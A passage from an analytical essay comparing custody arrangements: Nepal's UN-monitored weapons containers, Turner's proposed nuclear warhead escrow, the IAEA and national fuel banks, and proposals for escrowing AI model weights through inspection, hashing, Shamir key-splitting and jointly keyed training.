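
Nepal's civil war began in 1996 and ended in November 2006 with a peace accord between the government and the Communist Party of Nepal (Maoist). The Maoists would take part in elections for an assembly to write a new constitution. Neither side wanted to campaign while the other had an army in the field, but the Maoists would not surrender their weapons to a state they had fought for ten years. The two sides instead agreed to store weapons, on terms set out in PA-X's *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006).

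Maoist fighters moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones, and the army stayed largely in its barracks. At each main camp the Maoists put their weapons in white shipping containers behind a fence. The United Nations supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander kept the key. The UN's job was to make sure that nobody could use the key unnoticed:

- A camera covered the containers day and night, with floodlights after dark, and UN staff in the camp watched the pictures.
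- A device on each door recorded every opening.
- If anyone opened a door without first switching off the alarm, sirens sounded in both the UN's office and the commander's.
- UN monitors inspected the containers at random and without warning, with a Maoist representative present.

The army agreed to lock up as many weapons as the Maoists did, on the same terms, and also kept its own key. A committee of three UN officials, three army officers and three Maoists handled complaints. It decided by consensus, and if it could not agree, the UN's representative reported on who was complying.

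The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons. They kept 96 outside the camps to protect their leaders, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, a page in a university database on peace agreements. They kept another 524 for camp guards, one fewer than the agreement allowed. That left 2,855 in the containers. In April 2007 the army brought the same number of weapons to a barracks in Kathmandu, where UN teams barcoded each one and stored them all in 14 containers, according to UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*. The teams finished in three days. The army's weapons included machine guns and mortars as well as rifles.

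The exact match was partly symbolic. The army went on guarding borders, airports and banks, so it clearly had many other weapons. The Maoists' total is also odd, because they registered more than 31,000 fighters but only one weapon for every nine of them. Many of the fighters may never have had a gun, or the Maoists may have hidden some of their weapons. In March 2007 the UN was worried about reports that they had kept weapons and fighters outside the camps, according to UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms*. As in Syria, monitors could guard only what the owner had declared.

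The locks would not have delayed either side by more than a few minutes. According to the Peace Accords Matrix, the Maoists' weapons were never fully separated from the fighters, who lived beside them. Yet in October 2009 Karin Landgren, who headed the UN mission, reported few serious violations, and UN News (2009) quotes her as saying that the light monitoring presence reflected confidence in both parties. By then the Maoists had won more seats than any other party in the 2008 election and had led a government for nine months, so they had a good deal to lose by going back to war.

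The storage lasted much longer than planned because the parties could not agree on what should happen to the fighters. In 2010, with politics deadlocked after the prime minister resigned, Landgren urged them to settle quickly how monitoring would continue, Republica reported. The UN mission closed in January 2011 and left the monitoring to a Nepalese committee. In April 2012 the army took over the camps and the containers. Most of the fighters took cash and went home, and a small minority joined the army. The Maoists had handed their weapons to their old enemy, but only after more than five years in which they could have taken them back.

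### Turner's strategic escrow

Turner wanted to apply a similar arrangement to nuclear warheads. In the late 1990s the United States and Russia each had thousands of them ready to launch, many within minutes, and he thought that negotiated treaties were reducing the numbers far too slowly. Turner, in *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, a 1997 newspaper article adapted from his book, set out a faster way:

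1. The United States would take perhaps 1,000 warheads off their missiles and store them some distance away, without waiting for a treaty.
2. It would invite Russian observers to count the warheads going in and out, make surprise inventories, and check that no other warheads had taken their place on the missiles.
3. If Russia did the same, the United States would store another 2,000 to 3,000, and so on until each side had only about 1,000 ready to use.
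4. Britain, France and China would then join negotiations on putting the rest into storage, and preferably Israel, India and Pakistan too.

He took the method from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons on his own authority and Mikhail Gorbachev quickly responded in kind. Because each country would keep its stored warheads intact, neither side would ever own fewer than the other. He also expected France to accept the plan more easily for this reason, since it would be making its weapons less ready for use rather than giving them up.

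Turner called the plan "strategic escrow", but it lacks the main feature of an escrow, because no outsider would decide when to release the warheads. In *A New Nuclear Triad*, Turner (1998) gives the observers authority "only to count". If the owner took its warheads back, the observers would raise the alarm, and the owner would then need three or four days to reassemble the weapons. Diplomats could use that time to try to settle the dispute. His 1997 article put the delay at days or weeks. The two estimates are compatible if the shorter one is for the first few weapons. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Karas (2001) estimates hours to days for a single missile and weeks to months for tens or hundreds.

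Karas compares the idea to two gunslingers at a poker table who have left their guns with the barkeep. They can still fetch the guns and go outside to fight, but they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

### Would the two sides race to rearm?

Most of the criticism concerned what would happen in a crisis. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) argued that storing warheads separately would make a surprise attack more tempting. A country would probably keep its warheads at a few sites, which an enemy could destroy with a small number of weapons. Each side would therefore want to be the first to remount its warheads. They also thought the United States might hesitate to start remounting, for fear of provoking the attack it wanted to deter, and so let the other side finish first.

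A rough calculation shows when a race would be dangerous. Suppose all the warheads on both sides are in storage. The victim has S storage sites, and the attacker needs k warheads to destroy each one. The attacker has H hidden warheads ready to fire and can remount r more each day. If both sides need the same time to get their first warhead ready, the victim will have something to retaliate with only if it starts remounting within

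(kS − H) / r

days of the attacker. With ten sites, two warheads for each, ten warheads remounted a day and none hidden, the victim has two days to decide. Spreading its warheads over 50 sites would give it ten days but would also mean guarding 50 sites against thieves, a problem that Bailey and Barish raise too. If the attacker has hidden 20 warheads, ten sites give the victim no time at all.

Turner answered that a race to remount warheads would be pointless, because a few surviving warheads can do unacceptable damage and neither side could hope to find all of the other's submarines and mobile missiles. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher who favoured similar measures, made the same argument in testimony that Karas quotes. If the United States always had a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack, Russia would gain nothing important by remounting its warheads first,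 and the United States would feel little pressure to hurry.

This is a good answer for the first phase of Turner's plan, provided that each side's remaining 1,000 warheads are the ones hardest to destroy. It does not work for the last phase, when no warhead anywhere would be ready. A submarine is hard to find, but it cannot retaliate without warheads, and Bailey and Barish point out that it would have to come into port or meet a supply ship to collect them. Turner thought the world would be much safer with every warhead in storage. Storage might reduce the risk of accidents, but in a crisis, safety would depend on quick decisions by both governments.

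Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* replies differently, arguing that existing forces would also race to get ready in a crisis, and that planners could reduce the danger by designing a less alert force. Karas's figures support the first point. In the late 1990s the United States kept only 96 of its 432 submarine-launched missiles and none of its bombers on alert, so a crisis would have set off a rush to ready the rest anyway. Karas took the risks of high alert seriously, but he reviewed the main proposals and found none that convincingly met his tests. One test was that both sides should need about the same time to rearm, which he expected to be a bigger problem for Russia.

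Critics also doubted that the observers would be much use. Bailey and Barish predicted that in a crisis the host would treat them as enemy agents and restrict their access, which would make the crisis worse. North Korea expelled its inspectors four years later, though only after they had seen it cut the seals. Karas added that watching the storage sites achieves little if the owner has spare warheads elsewhere, so inspectors would have to check the missiles too. Turner had included missile inspections in 1997, but the 1998 version omits them.

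### Why matched deposits are easier to accept

| | North Korea's rods | Nepal's weapons | Turner's warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could open the store | North Korea | Each side, with its own key | Each owner |
| What the other side locked up | Nothing | The same number of weapons | The same number of warheads, if Russia followed |
| Time from opening to use | Seven or eight weeks for one bomb's worth of plutonium | Minutes | Three or four days at least |
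| Outcome | North Korea took the rods back after eight years | The army took over the Maoists' weapons after five years | Neither government adopted the plan |

The seals in Nepal gave far less delay than those in North Korea but lasted until a settlement, so the length of the delay does not explain why Nepal's held. The Maoists were getting the share of power they had been promised, while the reactors promised to North Korea were years late and its oil shipments had stopped. Both sides in Nepal had also locked up weapons.

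In Raub's inequality, honesty is the better choice when the hostage is worth more than the gain from cheating. Matched deposits reduce that gain. A side that breaks into its own store gets only a short lead, because the sirens alert the other side, which can do the same. This threat is credible because the other side has its own key and doesn't need a custodian's permission. For the same reason, neither side has to worry much about default. If one takes its weapons back, the other can do so too and return to its position before the deal. North Korea could also restore its position by cutting the seals, but the United States had no deposit to withdraw and could punish North Korea only by stopping payments that it had already stopped.

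Matching also makes a deposit look less like a surrender. Maoist commanders could tell their fighters that the army had locked up the same number of guns, even though those guns mattered much less to the army. A government asked to seal its only bomb material could not make that argument at home if its rival sealed nothing.

Few of the states in the other custody cases could have used this method, because only one side had the stockpile that caused the alarm. The United States could hardly have matched Iran's uranium or Syria's sarin with a deposit that either government would have considered equivalent. Matching suits rivals with similar holdings better, which might include two states that agree to have their AI chips monitored.

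Even then, each side's freedom to rearm as soon as the other does could also start a race to rearm. That danger was small in Nepal, because neither side could have destroyed the other's weapons by opening its own containers a few minutes earlier. With nuclear warheads, a lead of two days might be enough for one side to destroy the other's.

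## Fuel banks and other internationally held nuclear stocks

Iran, Syria and North Korea each had a stockpile before anyone proposed custody. A fuel bank is meant to prevent stockpiles, because a state with an assured supply of reactor fuel has less reason to build a plant that could produce one. Some writers on AI propose a similar trade, in which states that refrain from building the most advanced systems get access to a shared pool of computing power.

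A government that builds an enrichment plant for reactor fuel can also use it to make bomb material. According to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, America's 96 large power reactors need about 2,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, which takes some 15 million separative work units to produce. That is about 21 tonnes and 156,000 units for each reactor. Making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,820 units. A plant just big enough to feed one reactor could therefore make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 32 bombs a year instead.

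### Earlier plans for international stocks

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan that advisers under David Lilienthal had drafted. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material, leaving only safer work to governments. The advisers did not think inspectors could reliably police plants that rival governments ran themselves. They also wanted the authority to spread its plants and stocks among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain little lead over the others. Nepal had a similar balance, because each side could have reopened its own containers.

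Bernard Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Each government wanted the other to go first. The Soviet Union had more to lose by doing so, since it would have stopped its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs.

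The founders of the IAEA returned to the idea on a smaller scale in 1956. Article XII.A.5 of the agency's Statute allows it to require a state to deposit with the agency any plutonium or similar material beyond what the state needs for peaceful uses. The agency must return the material promptly when the state requests it for a peaceful use. The IAEA has never used this power. The power covers only projects that the agency assists or arrangements that the parties ask it to safeguard, and the United States and other exporters mostly preferred to deal with their customers directly. The standard safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not include it.

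From 1978 to 1982 the IAEA hosted talks on International Plutonium Storage, in which experts tried to put the article into practice. Several countries were beginning to separate large quantities of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The experts could not agree on a return clause. Some owners wanted to get their plutonium back by simply stating what it was for, while other governments wanted the agency to check the need and track the material after its return. The group finished with three alternative schemes and no agreement. The return clause in the Tehran Declaration of 2010 had a similar weakness.

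A fuel bank avoids this dispute because states that rely on it deposit nothing. It also needed no new treaty because the IAEA Statute already allowed the agency to buy fuel, or accept it as a gift, and sell it to a member state, as a 2006 IAEA legal paper explained.

### The IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan

The first money for the IAEA's fuel bank came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. In September 2006 it pledged $50 million with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. The pledge required governments to add $100 million and the IAEA's board to approve the bank within two years. NTI later extended the deadline three times.

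The United States gave $49.5 million, the European Union pledged up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pledged $10 million each, and Norway pledged $5 million. Kuwait's pledge completed the sum in March 2009, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, but the IAEA board did not approve the fuel bank plan until 3 December 2010. The vote was 28 to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent.

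A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar Russian reserve. Horner's country-by-country list of both votes shows that none of the eight voted for the bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained the second time, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the board, and Pakistan did not vote. American lobbying may have softened some of the opposition, but much of the drop in votes against came from changes in the board's membership. India moved from abstaining to voting yes, though it could not have drawn on the bank because it keeps some of its nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards. It said it would like to take part as a supplier.

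Kazakhstan, which has since offered to hold Iran's uranium too, volunteered to host the fuel bank in July 2011, but filling it took another eight years. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement in 2015 and opened the building, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in August 2017. The French company Orano supplied 32 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride on 17 October 2019, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, delivered the last 28 on 10 December. Kazatomprom's uranium was Kazakh, but a Russian plant had enriched it, so the bank depended partly on a supplier whose own customers might one day need its fuel.

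In January 2010 the IAEA's staff expected $150 million to pay for 60 to 80 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The agency ended up with 90 tonnes, probably because uranium prices fell after the Fukushima accident of 2011. According to the IAEA, the original pledges also cover the estimated running costs until 2036.

The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, so no state that might quarrel with a customer owns it. The Kazakh authorities are responsible for its safety and security, and the Ulba plant looks after it day to day. But the IAEA cannot move the cylinders without Kazakhstan's cooperation. The easiest routes out run through Russia or China, and the agency signed transit agreements with both.

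### How a state would draw on the bank

A state applies to the IAEA's Director General, who decides whether it meets five conditions that the IAEA sets out:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a power reactor.
2. The state cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way.
3. The IAEA's latest safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
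4. The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.
5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which inspectors would also monitor the uranium from the bank.

The Director General has to keep the board informed but does not need its vote, which gives an applicant some protection from a hostile majority. However, the board can still take up a safeguards problem, making the applicant ineligible under the fourth condition. Iran would be ineligible on that ground today, since the board reported it to the Security Council in September 2026.

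An applicant that meets the conditions signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders only after payment, and they leave by train for a factory that can make the uranium into fuel. The customer may use it only in a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. The limit on enrichment matters because a state with centrifuges could turn the 21 tonnes that one reactor uses in a year into material for about 40 bombs.

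The IAEA valued Russia's 120-tonne reserve at roughly $250 million in 2010. At that price, a year's supply for one reactor would cost a little over $40 million. The bank guarantees that some uranium will be available but doesn't fix the price, which would probably rise in a crisis serious enough to open the bank. A poor state might struggle to pay that much in advance.

Critics doubted that a Director General could judge whether the conditions had been met. A 2009 Carnegie Endowment commentary noted that the IAEA does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts. Suppliers and customers usually leave disputes to arbitrators, who can take months or years. The commentary also asked how the agency could confirm that a state had found no fuel on the market. The board answered part of this objection by making the test whether supply has failed, so the agency does not have to decide who broke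 a contract. The Director General must still decide whether an applicant has tried every other seller, which could be awkward if a rival supplier offers fuel at an unreasonable price.

A more practical weakness is that reactors do not run on uranium hexafluoride. A factory must first make it into fuel assemblies designed for the reactor, and for some reactors only one or two companies can do so. If the supplier that cut off a state was also the only company making its assemblies, the state could own plenty of enriched uranium and still have to shut its reactor. Iran faced the same difficulty with the Tehran Research Reactor in 2009.

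### What 90 tonnes would fuel

Suppose a country has one reactor of about 1,000 megawatts, close to the American average, and loses its supplier. The reactor uses 21 tonnes of LEU a year, so 90 tonnes would last

90 / 21 = 4.3 years

The IAEA gives a lower figure, saying the bank could power a large city for three years. The difference may come from whether the 90 tonnes are counted as uranium or as uranium hexafluoride. The agency describes them as uranium hexafluoride, which is 68 percent uranium by weight. That would be 61 tonnes of uranium, enough for 2.9 years. But the bank received 60 full cylinders of a standard type that holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium each, which makes 90 tonnes of uranium. The higher figure therefore looks more accurate for a reactor that is already running. A new reactor would use most of the bank's stock to fill its core for the first time.

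Three or four years should be enough to find another supplier or wait out a political quarrel. The bank helps much less if a country has many reactors or if several countries lose their supply at once. South Korea, with some 25 reactors, would use up the stock in about two months. A State Department official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out".

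### The Russian and American reserves

Russia and the United States each set up a reserve before the IAEA's bank had any uranium. Russia's reserve, at Angarsk in Siberia, opened in December 2010, and Russia pays for all of it. It covers only supplies cut off for political reasons, not those interrupted by technical failures or commercial disputes. According to the IAEA, applicants go to the agency, and if the Director General finds that one meets the criteria, he asks Russia to deliver the uranium to St Petersburg.

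The American Assured Fuel Supply began in 2005, when the US energy secretary set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy had it diluted to about 290 tonnes of LEU, used some of that to pay for the work, and kept about 230 tonnes. At first only foreign customers could apply. Congress then asked the department to include American utilities, reasoning that the US contribution to the IAEA's bank had freed some of the uranium. Under the notice that opened the reserve (Federal Register, 2011), foreign customers must buy through an American company, which needs an export licence. A committee of officials advises the energy secretary, and the State Department must agree to any sale abroad.

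| | IAEA bank | Angarsk | American reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU | 90 tonnes | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes |
| Would run one reactor for | About 4 years | About 6 years | About 11 years |
| Owner until release | IAEA | Russia | United States |
| Who decides | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General, who then asks Russia to deliver | US energy secretary |
| What the buyer pays | Cost of restocking | Market price | Market price |
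| Known withdrawals | None | None | None |

The Director General's decision carries less weight at Angarsk than in Kazakhstan, because Russia owns and holds the uranium. Russia has promised to deliver, but a customer that Russia had cut off might reasonably doubt that promise. The American reserve gives a foreign customer the least protection, because the government that might have cut off its fuel also decides whether to open the reserve. Still, the three are more useful together than any one alone, because a state at odds with either Washington or Moscow could apply to the other.

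Britain and other supplier governments offered a cheaper kind of assurance, which the IAEA also approved. They would promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts for political reasons. The scheme requires no stored uranium, but the customer has only the supplier's word, and custody was meant to provide stronger assurance than that.

### No known withdrawals

As of late 2026, there is no public record of any country drawing fuel from any of the three reserves. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the Ulba plant as saying that nobody had asked for the IAEA's uranium since the bank filled up in December 2019. The American reserve had received one application by May 2024, which the applicant withdrew as untimely before officials acted on it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Extension of Collection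 of Information* (2024). The department added that a complete disruption in the supply of LEU had never occurred.

The IAEA expected states to use its bank only rarely, and the bank can reassure them without being used. The absence of withdrawals is therefore not a failure, but it also means that nobody has tested the release procedure. A government deciding whether to rely on the bank has to judge it from the rules alone.

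### Who needs a fuel bank?

Critics have argued that the commercial market already makes supply secure. Several companies sell enrichment, most customers can change supplier, and utilities order fuel well ahead. The record so far supports the critics, but the market is concentrated. GAO cites an estimate that four companies hold more than 99 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and that a Russian company has about 40 percent. The United States has banned imports of Russian LEU since August 2024, though companies that can't find another source may get waivers until the end of 2027. Russia still met about a fifth of American demand in 2024. The three reserves together could not replace the market, because they would keep the American fleet running for only about 11 weeks if it lost all its suppliers. They could supply a few small customers that a large supplier had chosen to cut off.

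It is also doubtful that fuel security is what leads governments to enrich uranium. Some want the prestige of an advanced industry, and some want to be able to build a bomb later without having decided to do so. A small piece of arithmetic shows when a bank could change a decision. Let p be the yearly chance of a cut-off, L the loss it would cause, and r the chance that the bank delivers in time. Let E be the extra yearly cost of enriching at home rather than buying, and H the yearly value the government puts on having the plant for prestige or as a weapon option. Without a bank the government builds a plant if pL + H is greater than E. The bank changes its mind only if

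p(1 − r)L < E − H < pL

Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $500 million, enriching uranium at home costs an extra $16 million a year, and a fuel bank would prevent the loss in 80 percent of cut-offs. A government that sees a 1 percent chance of a cut-off each year expects to lose $5 million a year, so it buys fuel abroad with or without the bank. A government that sees a 5 percent chance expects to lose $25 million a year, so it builds an enrichment plant if there is no bank. With the bank, its expected loss falls to $5 million and it buys abroad. If either government also values the option of making a weapon at $20 million a year, it builds the plant whether or not there is a bank.

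The bank therefore matters most to a government that seriously fears a cut-off and has no other motive for enriching. There may be few such governments. A government that expects its suppliers to abandon it is often one that other governments suspect of wanting a bomb, and it may have a safeguards case before the IAEA's board. That case would make it ineligible, so r would be zero. NTI also notes that states such as Iran may not regard the Director General as neutral.

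### The argument over rights

Developing countries also objected that suppliers would use fuel banks to divide the world into states that may enrich uranium and states that may not. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the International Peace Institute (2010) noted that some governments saw the fuel proposals as an attempt to erode it. Their suspicion had some basis, because supporters of the early proposals wanted customers to give up enrichment in return for fuel. In IAEA discussions, some members even objected to calling enrichment a "sensitive" technology. Seed Daily reported that Iran's ambassador, Soltanieh, criticised the British scheme's eligibility rules as "discriminative".

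Supporters answered that a country may acquire enrichment technology for honest reasons and a later government may misuse it. Corey Hinderstein of NTI, who made this argument to Horner, added that as more countries acquire the technology, it becomes more likely that one of them will export it to someone who will misuse it. This is a fair reply to those who wanted enrichment treated like any other industry, but it does not justify exempting countries that already enrich.

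The IAEA gave way, writing in its plan for the bank that a right to buy fuel would not require "giving up the right to establish or further develop a national fuel cycle". Arms Control Today (2015) reports that the board and member states also stressed that the bank would add to states' existing rights. These assurances probably helped to win the vote, but they also meant that customers no longer had to promise anything about enrichment in exchange for fuel. A customer's rivals therefore have no assurance beyond the hope that it will find buying fuel more convenient than enriching uranium itself.

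Russia asked more of participating countries at a separate institution, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, also at Angarsk. *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova, 2008) traces the centre to a 2005 Russian proposal that Iran take a share in an enrichment plant in Russia. Members get access to enrichment services but not to the technology, and the centre is open to countries that do not plan enrichment plants of their own. This is closer to a real exchange, but it mostly suits countries that have no such plans to give up. Iran, which had enrichment plans, turned down the original offer.

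### Has a bank changed any state's mind?

No state is known to have given up enrichment because of a fuel bank. The United Arab Emirates is the most plausible candidate, since it renounced enrichment and helped to pay for the IAEA's bank. But it renounced enrichment in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, a year before the IAEA's board approved the bank and ten years before the first uranium arrived there. American nuclear cooperation was a much more immediate reward. The agreement allows the Emirates to ask for new terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones.

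The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement on 22 July 2026 that could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study. President Donald Trump put the agreement in doubt the next day by requiring Saudi Arabia to normalise relations with Israel first. According to *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment* (Kim, 2026), South Korea is watching closely because it has long sought American consent to enrich uranium. South Korea co-sponsored the 2010 resolution that created the IAEA's fuel bank. But it has a better commercial case for enrichment than most countries, and the bank is far too small for its reactors, so its interest in enrichment is weak evidence against fuel banks for countries new to nuclear power. Saudi Arabia is a harder case for supporters of fuel banks, because it has no power reactors yet and is the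 kind of newcomer they had in mind.

The bank may have had some influence that nobody can see, because a government that quietly decides against enrichment leaves little evidence of its reasons. It could also weaken a government's claim that it must enrich uranium because it cannot trust its suppliers, as ElBaradei hoped the 2009 fuel swap would do with Iran. But most countries with nuclear power were already buying fuel abroad before any of these reserves existed, and the commercial market is enough to explain their choice.

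## Proposals to place AI model weights in escrow

An AI developer that hands over a model's weights may still have an identical copy, whereas Iran no longer had the enriched uranium it shipped to Russia in 2015. Custody of weights therefore reassures a rival only if the developer has no other copy it can use.

A copy is easy to keep because the file is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of weights in modern models at hundreds of billions to trillions. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up

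1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

which fits on one drive. In 2024 a drive with twice that capacity cost about $90, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Syria's chemicals left the country in nineteen shipments over nearly six months, while one person could carry a leading AI model out of a building in a pocket. The thief would still need a large number of chips to make much use of it, which is one reason why many proposals concentrate on chips instead.

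People use "escrow" for several different arrangements. An outside party might hold a copy of the weights for inspection, a digital fingerprint of them, or part of a key that unlocks them. It might also take part in the training, so that the developer never has an unlocked copy. Only the arrangements that use keys could give anyone exclusive custody.

### A copy for inspection

A rival government may want to test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The developer won't let the rival read the weights, since that would amount to giving the model away. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare their weights, data and code confidentially, and that the tests run in what they call a trusted cluster. The rival supplies and guards the computers, so it can believe the results. The developer controls every connection to the outside, so its weights cannot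 leave. The test might report only a pass or a fail, which is one bit of information, compared with the eight trillion bits in a one-terabyte file.

Some AI chips already have a security feature, confidential computing, that does part of this job. It lets the developer share encrypted data with one agreed program and nothing else. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy software. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such tests in a neutral data centre that both sides would inspect and monitor, preferably in a country aligned with neither.

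A rival can learn what a model can do by inspecting it, but the developer keeps its own copy. If the developer abandons the agreement, it loses the copy in the neutral data centre and continues using its own.

A deposited copy could still work as a hostage if the custodian punished cheating by giving the weights to the rival or publishing them, so that the developer lost its lead. In Raub's inequality, K would then be the value of being the only one with the model. But if governments made the agreement because the model was dangerous, publishing it would spread the danger. The developer would know that the custodian might sensibly refuse to carry out the threat.

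### A fingerprint of the declared model

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. One common type is 32 bytes long, however large the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A developer can therefore give a rival its model's hash without revealing anything about the model. If the developer later presents a different model as the one it declared, the hashes will not match.

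*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) describes a way to check that the model in use is the one that underwent a safety test. A protected area of the chip would hash the weights and code during the test and again when the developer deployed the model. Scher and Thiergart thought at the time that this technology was very close to ready, but they were unsure whether existing chips were secure enough.

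They also describe a "cryptographic escrow", which they credit to Philippe and colleagues (2019). A state submits its full declaration at the start, encrypted so that it cannot be changed later, and reveals it piece by piece as talks progress. This would help a government that is afraid to disclose all its assets before it receives anything in return. But the stockpile stays where it was, and no third party decides when to release it.

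A hash records only what the developer declared, so it cannot reveal omissions like those in Syria's list. A developer can also evade it easily after the declaration. One more day of training changes the weights slightly but the hash completely, so an inspector who found the altered file could not tell from its hash that it was nearly the same model.

### Splitting the key

If the developer encrypts the weights, the file is useless without the key, and the developer can divide the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover a key, the developer hides it in the formula for a curve. Say the key is 5. The developer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and writes

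f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

The five holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 19, f(3) = 32, f(4) = 49 and f(5) = 70. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out where it starts. For the first three holders, the calculation is

3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5

Two holders could draw any number of such curves through their two points, each giving a different key. Real keys are far longer, and real systems keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

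A threshold protects against both dishonest and absent holders. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of giving in to pressure from the developer and a 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to help when a release is due.

| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance that a rightful release fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
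| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Harack and colleagues warn that if every holder must agree to a release, each has a veto, and an attacker who destroys one site can block all future releases. They discuss secret sharing for the licences that would switch on AI chips. For weights, they suggest adding neutral parties' keys to those of the two sides. Splitting the key to a model's weights into five shares, any three of which could unlock them, would combine these ideas.

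The figures in the table depend on the holders acting independently. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with identity records in China rather than model weights, points out that if a state appoints all the key-holders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". If two of the five holders already side with the developer, the developer needs only one of the other three, and the chance of a wrongful release rises from 0.9 percent to 27 percent.

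The parties can also choose who settles disputes by how they divide the shares. If the developer's government and its rival hold two shares each and a neutral body holds the fifth, the neutral body can give either side a majority. The Tehran Declaration had no such judge. The rival would have to trust the neutral body, though, because the rival could not block a release that the neutral body and the developer's government both wanted.

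Even trustworthy holders control only the encrypted file. The developer had the weights before encrypting them, so the rival has to trust that the developer deleted every unencrypted copy. After a release, whoever reassembles the key can make unlimited copies of the weights.

### Training under jointly held keys

Harack and colleagues describe a way to lock a model before its developer ever has a usable copy:

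1. The developer and the rival inspect the data centre's hardware and agree on the software that will do the locking.
2. Each side supplies a key that locks data and keeps the matching key that unlocks it.
3. The developer trains the model. The weights exist in unlocked form only inside the protected hardware.
4. When the weights leave that hardware, it locks them with both keys, so neither side can open the file alone.
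5. The file goes to a neutral data centre for testing.
6. If the model passes, the rival gives the developer its unlocking key. The rival never sees the weights.

The rival, or a neutral body in its place, could turn this temporary lock into exclusive custody by keeping its key after the tests. Harack and colleagues mostly envisage a temporary lock, but they note that the rival could withhold its key if the test results were inconsistent. If the agreement then collapsed, the developer would presumably never get the model and would have to train it again. The developer is in effect posting the cost of the training run as a hostage, and it faces the danger Williamson described, that the holder will contrive a breach. The two sides would need to define a failed test much more precisely than the ministers in Tehran defined a violation.

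The developer could still use a locked model if the model ran inside the jointly controlled data centre and only its outputs left. No depositor of uranium has had that advantage; Iran, for example, could not have run a reactor on uranium stored in Turkey.

The scheme demands a lot of the hardware, which must distinguish weights from other outgoing data because answers to users have to pass unlocked. A large model runs on many chips, and in early 2025 most AI chips could not encrypt data on their fastest connections. Harack and colleagues also warn that a developer might smuggle information out in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like noise. They knew of no system that kept a developer's work fully secret while letting the developer prove exactly what it had run, though they thought existing hardware could come close. Joint keys also come too late for existing models,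 because their developers have already had the weights unlocked.

Scher and Thiergart list some looser alternatives. A developer could keep the weights inside the data centre where it trained them, or encrypt them so that only certain chips can unlock them. It could also split the model so that another party has to take part every time it runs. An internationally monitored data centre might hold just one layer of the model. In a model with a trillion weights and 100 equal layers, that is ten billion weights, or 1 percent of the total. Scher and Thiergart caution that the developer might train a replacement for the missing layer. The developer would see that layer's inputs and outputs each time the model ran, which would give it plenty of training data.

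| Arrangement | What the outsider holds | Does the developer have a usable copy? | What the rival has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A copy of the weights | Yes | The developer uses the model it submitted |
| Hash | A fingerprint | Yes | The declaration is complete |
| Split key | Shares of the key | Not if it deleted every unlocked copy | The deletion was complete and the holders do not collude |
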